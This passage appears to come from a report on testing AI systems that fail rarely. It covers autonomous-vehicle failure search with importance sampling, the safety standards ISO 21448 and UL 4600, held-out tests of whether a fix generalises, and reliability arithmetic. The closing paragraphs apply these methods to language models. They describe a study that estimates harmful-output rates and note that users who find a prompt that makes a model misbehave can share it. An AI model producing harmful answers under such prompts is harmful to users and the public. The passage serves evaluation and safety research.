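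A simpler aim is to find failures without estimating how often they happen. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck from Torc Robotics. Another vehicle cut in front of the simulated truck while the researchers added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the rule of 3/*n*, the collision rate could still be up to about one in 670 runs.

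The team then used two methods that learn which errors cause trouble. One produced a collision in 95% of 300 runs, but its errors were very unlikely and mostly followed a single pattern. The other produced collisions in only about 3% of runs, but its errors were more varied and about as likely as the random ones. The truck could not have braked in time in four of the second method's nine collisions, and the planner was at fault in the other five.

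Those five failures show engineers what to fix. They don't show that the truck is dangerous, since nobody knows how often its real sensors make such errors. The 2,000 clean runs don't prove that it is safe either. The researchers set up the search to find only collisions caused by a misjudged position, so it would not have revealed a truck that drives into an empty closed lane.

### What the safety standards ask

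Two standards deal directly with hazards that nobody has thought of. One of them, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the international standards body ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance. The standard therefore applies to cars in which nothing has broken. For example, a specification has a gap if it requires the car to slow down for deep water when it should stop. A car that fails to recognise a ramp-closure sign has reached a limit in its performance.

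ISO 21448's table of contents lists one clause on the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on what to monitor once the cars are in use. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the aim, which is for a developer to prove that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is unlikely enough to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

It is harder to decide how low is "low enough." *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) examines how the standard handles numerical evidence and suggests improvements. In the standard, an acceptance criterion is the level of risk that a developer considers tolerable, and a validation target is the test result that would show the system meets it. For example, if the criterion is at most one injury from an unknown hazard per ten million miles, the 3/*n* rule gives a target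 of 30 million miles without such an injury. Meeting that target in Phoenix would show only that the system meets the criterion in Phoenix.

UL 4600, an American standard that Phil Koopman helped develop, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. UL says the standard prescribes the topics the argument must cover. But it doesn't set a pass mark, define an acceptable level of risk or cover road testing. According to GlobalSpec, its lists of things to consider are deliberately incomplete, and developers have to add whatever else is relevant to their vehicle and the conditions it is designed to operate in.

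UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking the argument after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post on Koopman's blog, gives the number of collisions as an example of a lagging indicator, which rises only after harm has occurred. Its example of a leading indicator is the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect, because another sensor may still catch them. Entries into closed lanes would be a good leading indicator for Waymo, since none of the known entries led to a reported collision.

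The standards' questions are sensible, but a company can follow both standards and still choose its own scenarios and decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. An outsider can't judge the result without seeing the evidence.

### Has a fix generalised?

After a repair, engineers usually replay the scene that went wrong. The car should pass, but it would also pass if the repair worked only for that scene. A better test uses variants the developers have never seen. An outside body could design several hundred freeway closures, keep them secret, and test each software release on a new selection.

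The variants should get steadily less like the original failure. For the Bay Area entries, the most similar ones would have slightly wider or narrower gaps between the cones. Others would replace the cones with barrels, or have half of them knocked over at night in the rain. The least similar would have no cones at all, only patrol cars weaving across the lanes. If the new software does much better on the most similar variants and no better on the rest, it has learned a particular layout. If the improvement shrinks gradually as the variants become less similar, it has probably learned something more general about closed roads. The driving model that learned to brake for inserted objects passed a small test of this kind, because it then also braked more for animals.

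The test also needs open lanes that resemble closed ones, such as where cones are stacked on a parked truck or left on the shoulder. Otherwise a car could get a perfect score by avoiding every cone. Suppose the old and new software are each tested on 200 closed lanes and 200 open lookalikes.

| | Closed lanes entered | Open lanes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 20 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| New software | 4 of 200 | 40 of 200 |

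The new software may just be more cautious, although a company that reported only the first column could say that it had cut entries by 80%. If the software's evidence for a closure follows one bell curve for open lanes and another of equal width for closed lanes, these results imply that the centres of the curves are 3.2 standard deviations apart for the old version and 2.9 for the new one. By that measure, the new software is slightly worse at telling closed lanes from open ones. It may still be worth releasing if entering a work zone is much more dangerous than refusing an open lane.

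Even a large secret test contains only situations its designers thought of. The best check for what they missed is how often cars on the road meet a new kind of surprise, counted as described in the section on the long tail. The counts need to be large, because a fall from 20 new kinds of surprise in one quarter to 12 over the same distance in the next could easily be chance. Each city and season also needs its own count, since a low rate in July does not mean the rate will be low in January.

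No public evidence of this kind exists for Waymo's freeway fixes. The DMV's conditions for returning to freeways are broad enough to include unseen variants, but the agency has not said publicly what test it would accept.

### Testing other AI systems

The same arithmetic applies to any AI system that seldom fails. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's self-driving AI team, calls progress in reliability a "march of nines", where going from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Even if the work stays the same, each further nine takes about ten times as many trials to demonstrate. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester needs about 300 clean trials to show 99% reliability, 3,000 for 99.9% and 30,000 for 99.99%. A demonstration with 20 successes in a row is compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

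Feng and colleagues expect their approach to help with medical robots and aerospace systems, where failures are also rare and serious. They cite the engineer Mary Cummings's *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) on the difficulty of using AI in such settings. Testing on held-out groups matters just as much outside driving, as the tumour detectors showed. A hospital that buys a tumour detector should test it on its own slides instead of relying on the score from another hospital.

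Importance sampling also works for language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses it to estimate how often a model produces a harmful answer. The researchers sample from an altered version of the model that gives such answers more often, then weight each answer to recover the original model's rate. For a given prompt, these weights are easier to calculate than the weights for cars, because a language model assigns an exact probability to every answer, while car testers must estimate from traffic data how often other drivers cut in.

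Choosing test prompts for a general-purpose AI system is harder than choosing test conditions for a car. Driving can be measured in miles, and there is a long record of how human drivers perform per mile. An AI system may write a poem and then edit a company's database, and no comparable record exists of how often people make mistakes across such varied tasks. A failure rate per request would depend almost entirely on which requests the tester included.

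Snowstorms occur regardless of the weaknesses in a car's software, so it makes sense to weight each hazard by how often it occurs naturally. But some language model users search for failures on purpose, and someone who finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave can use it thousands of times and share it with others. An importance-sampling estimate gives almost no weight to a prompt that ordinary users would write once in a billion requests, even though that prompt could cause most of the harm.
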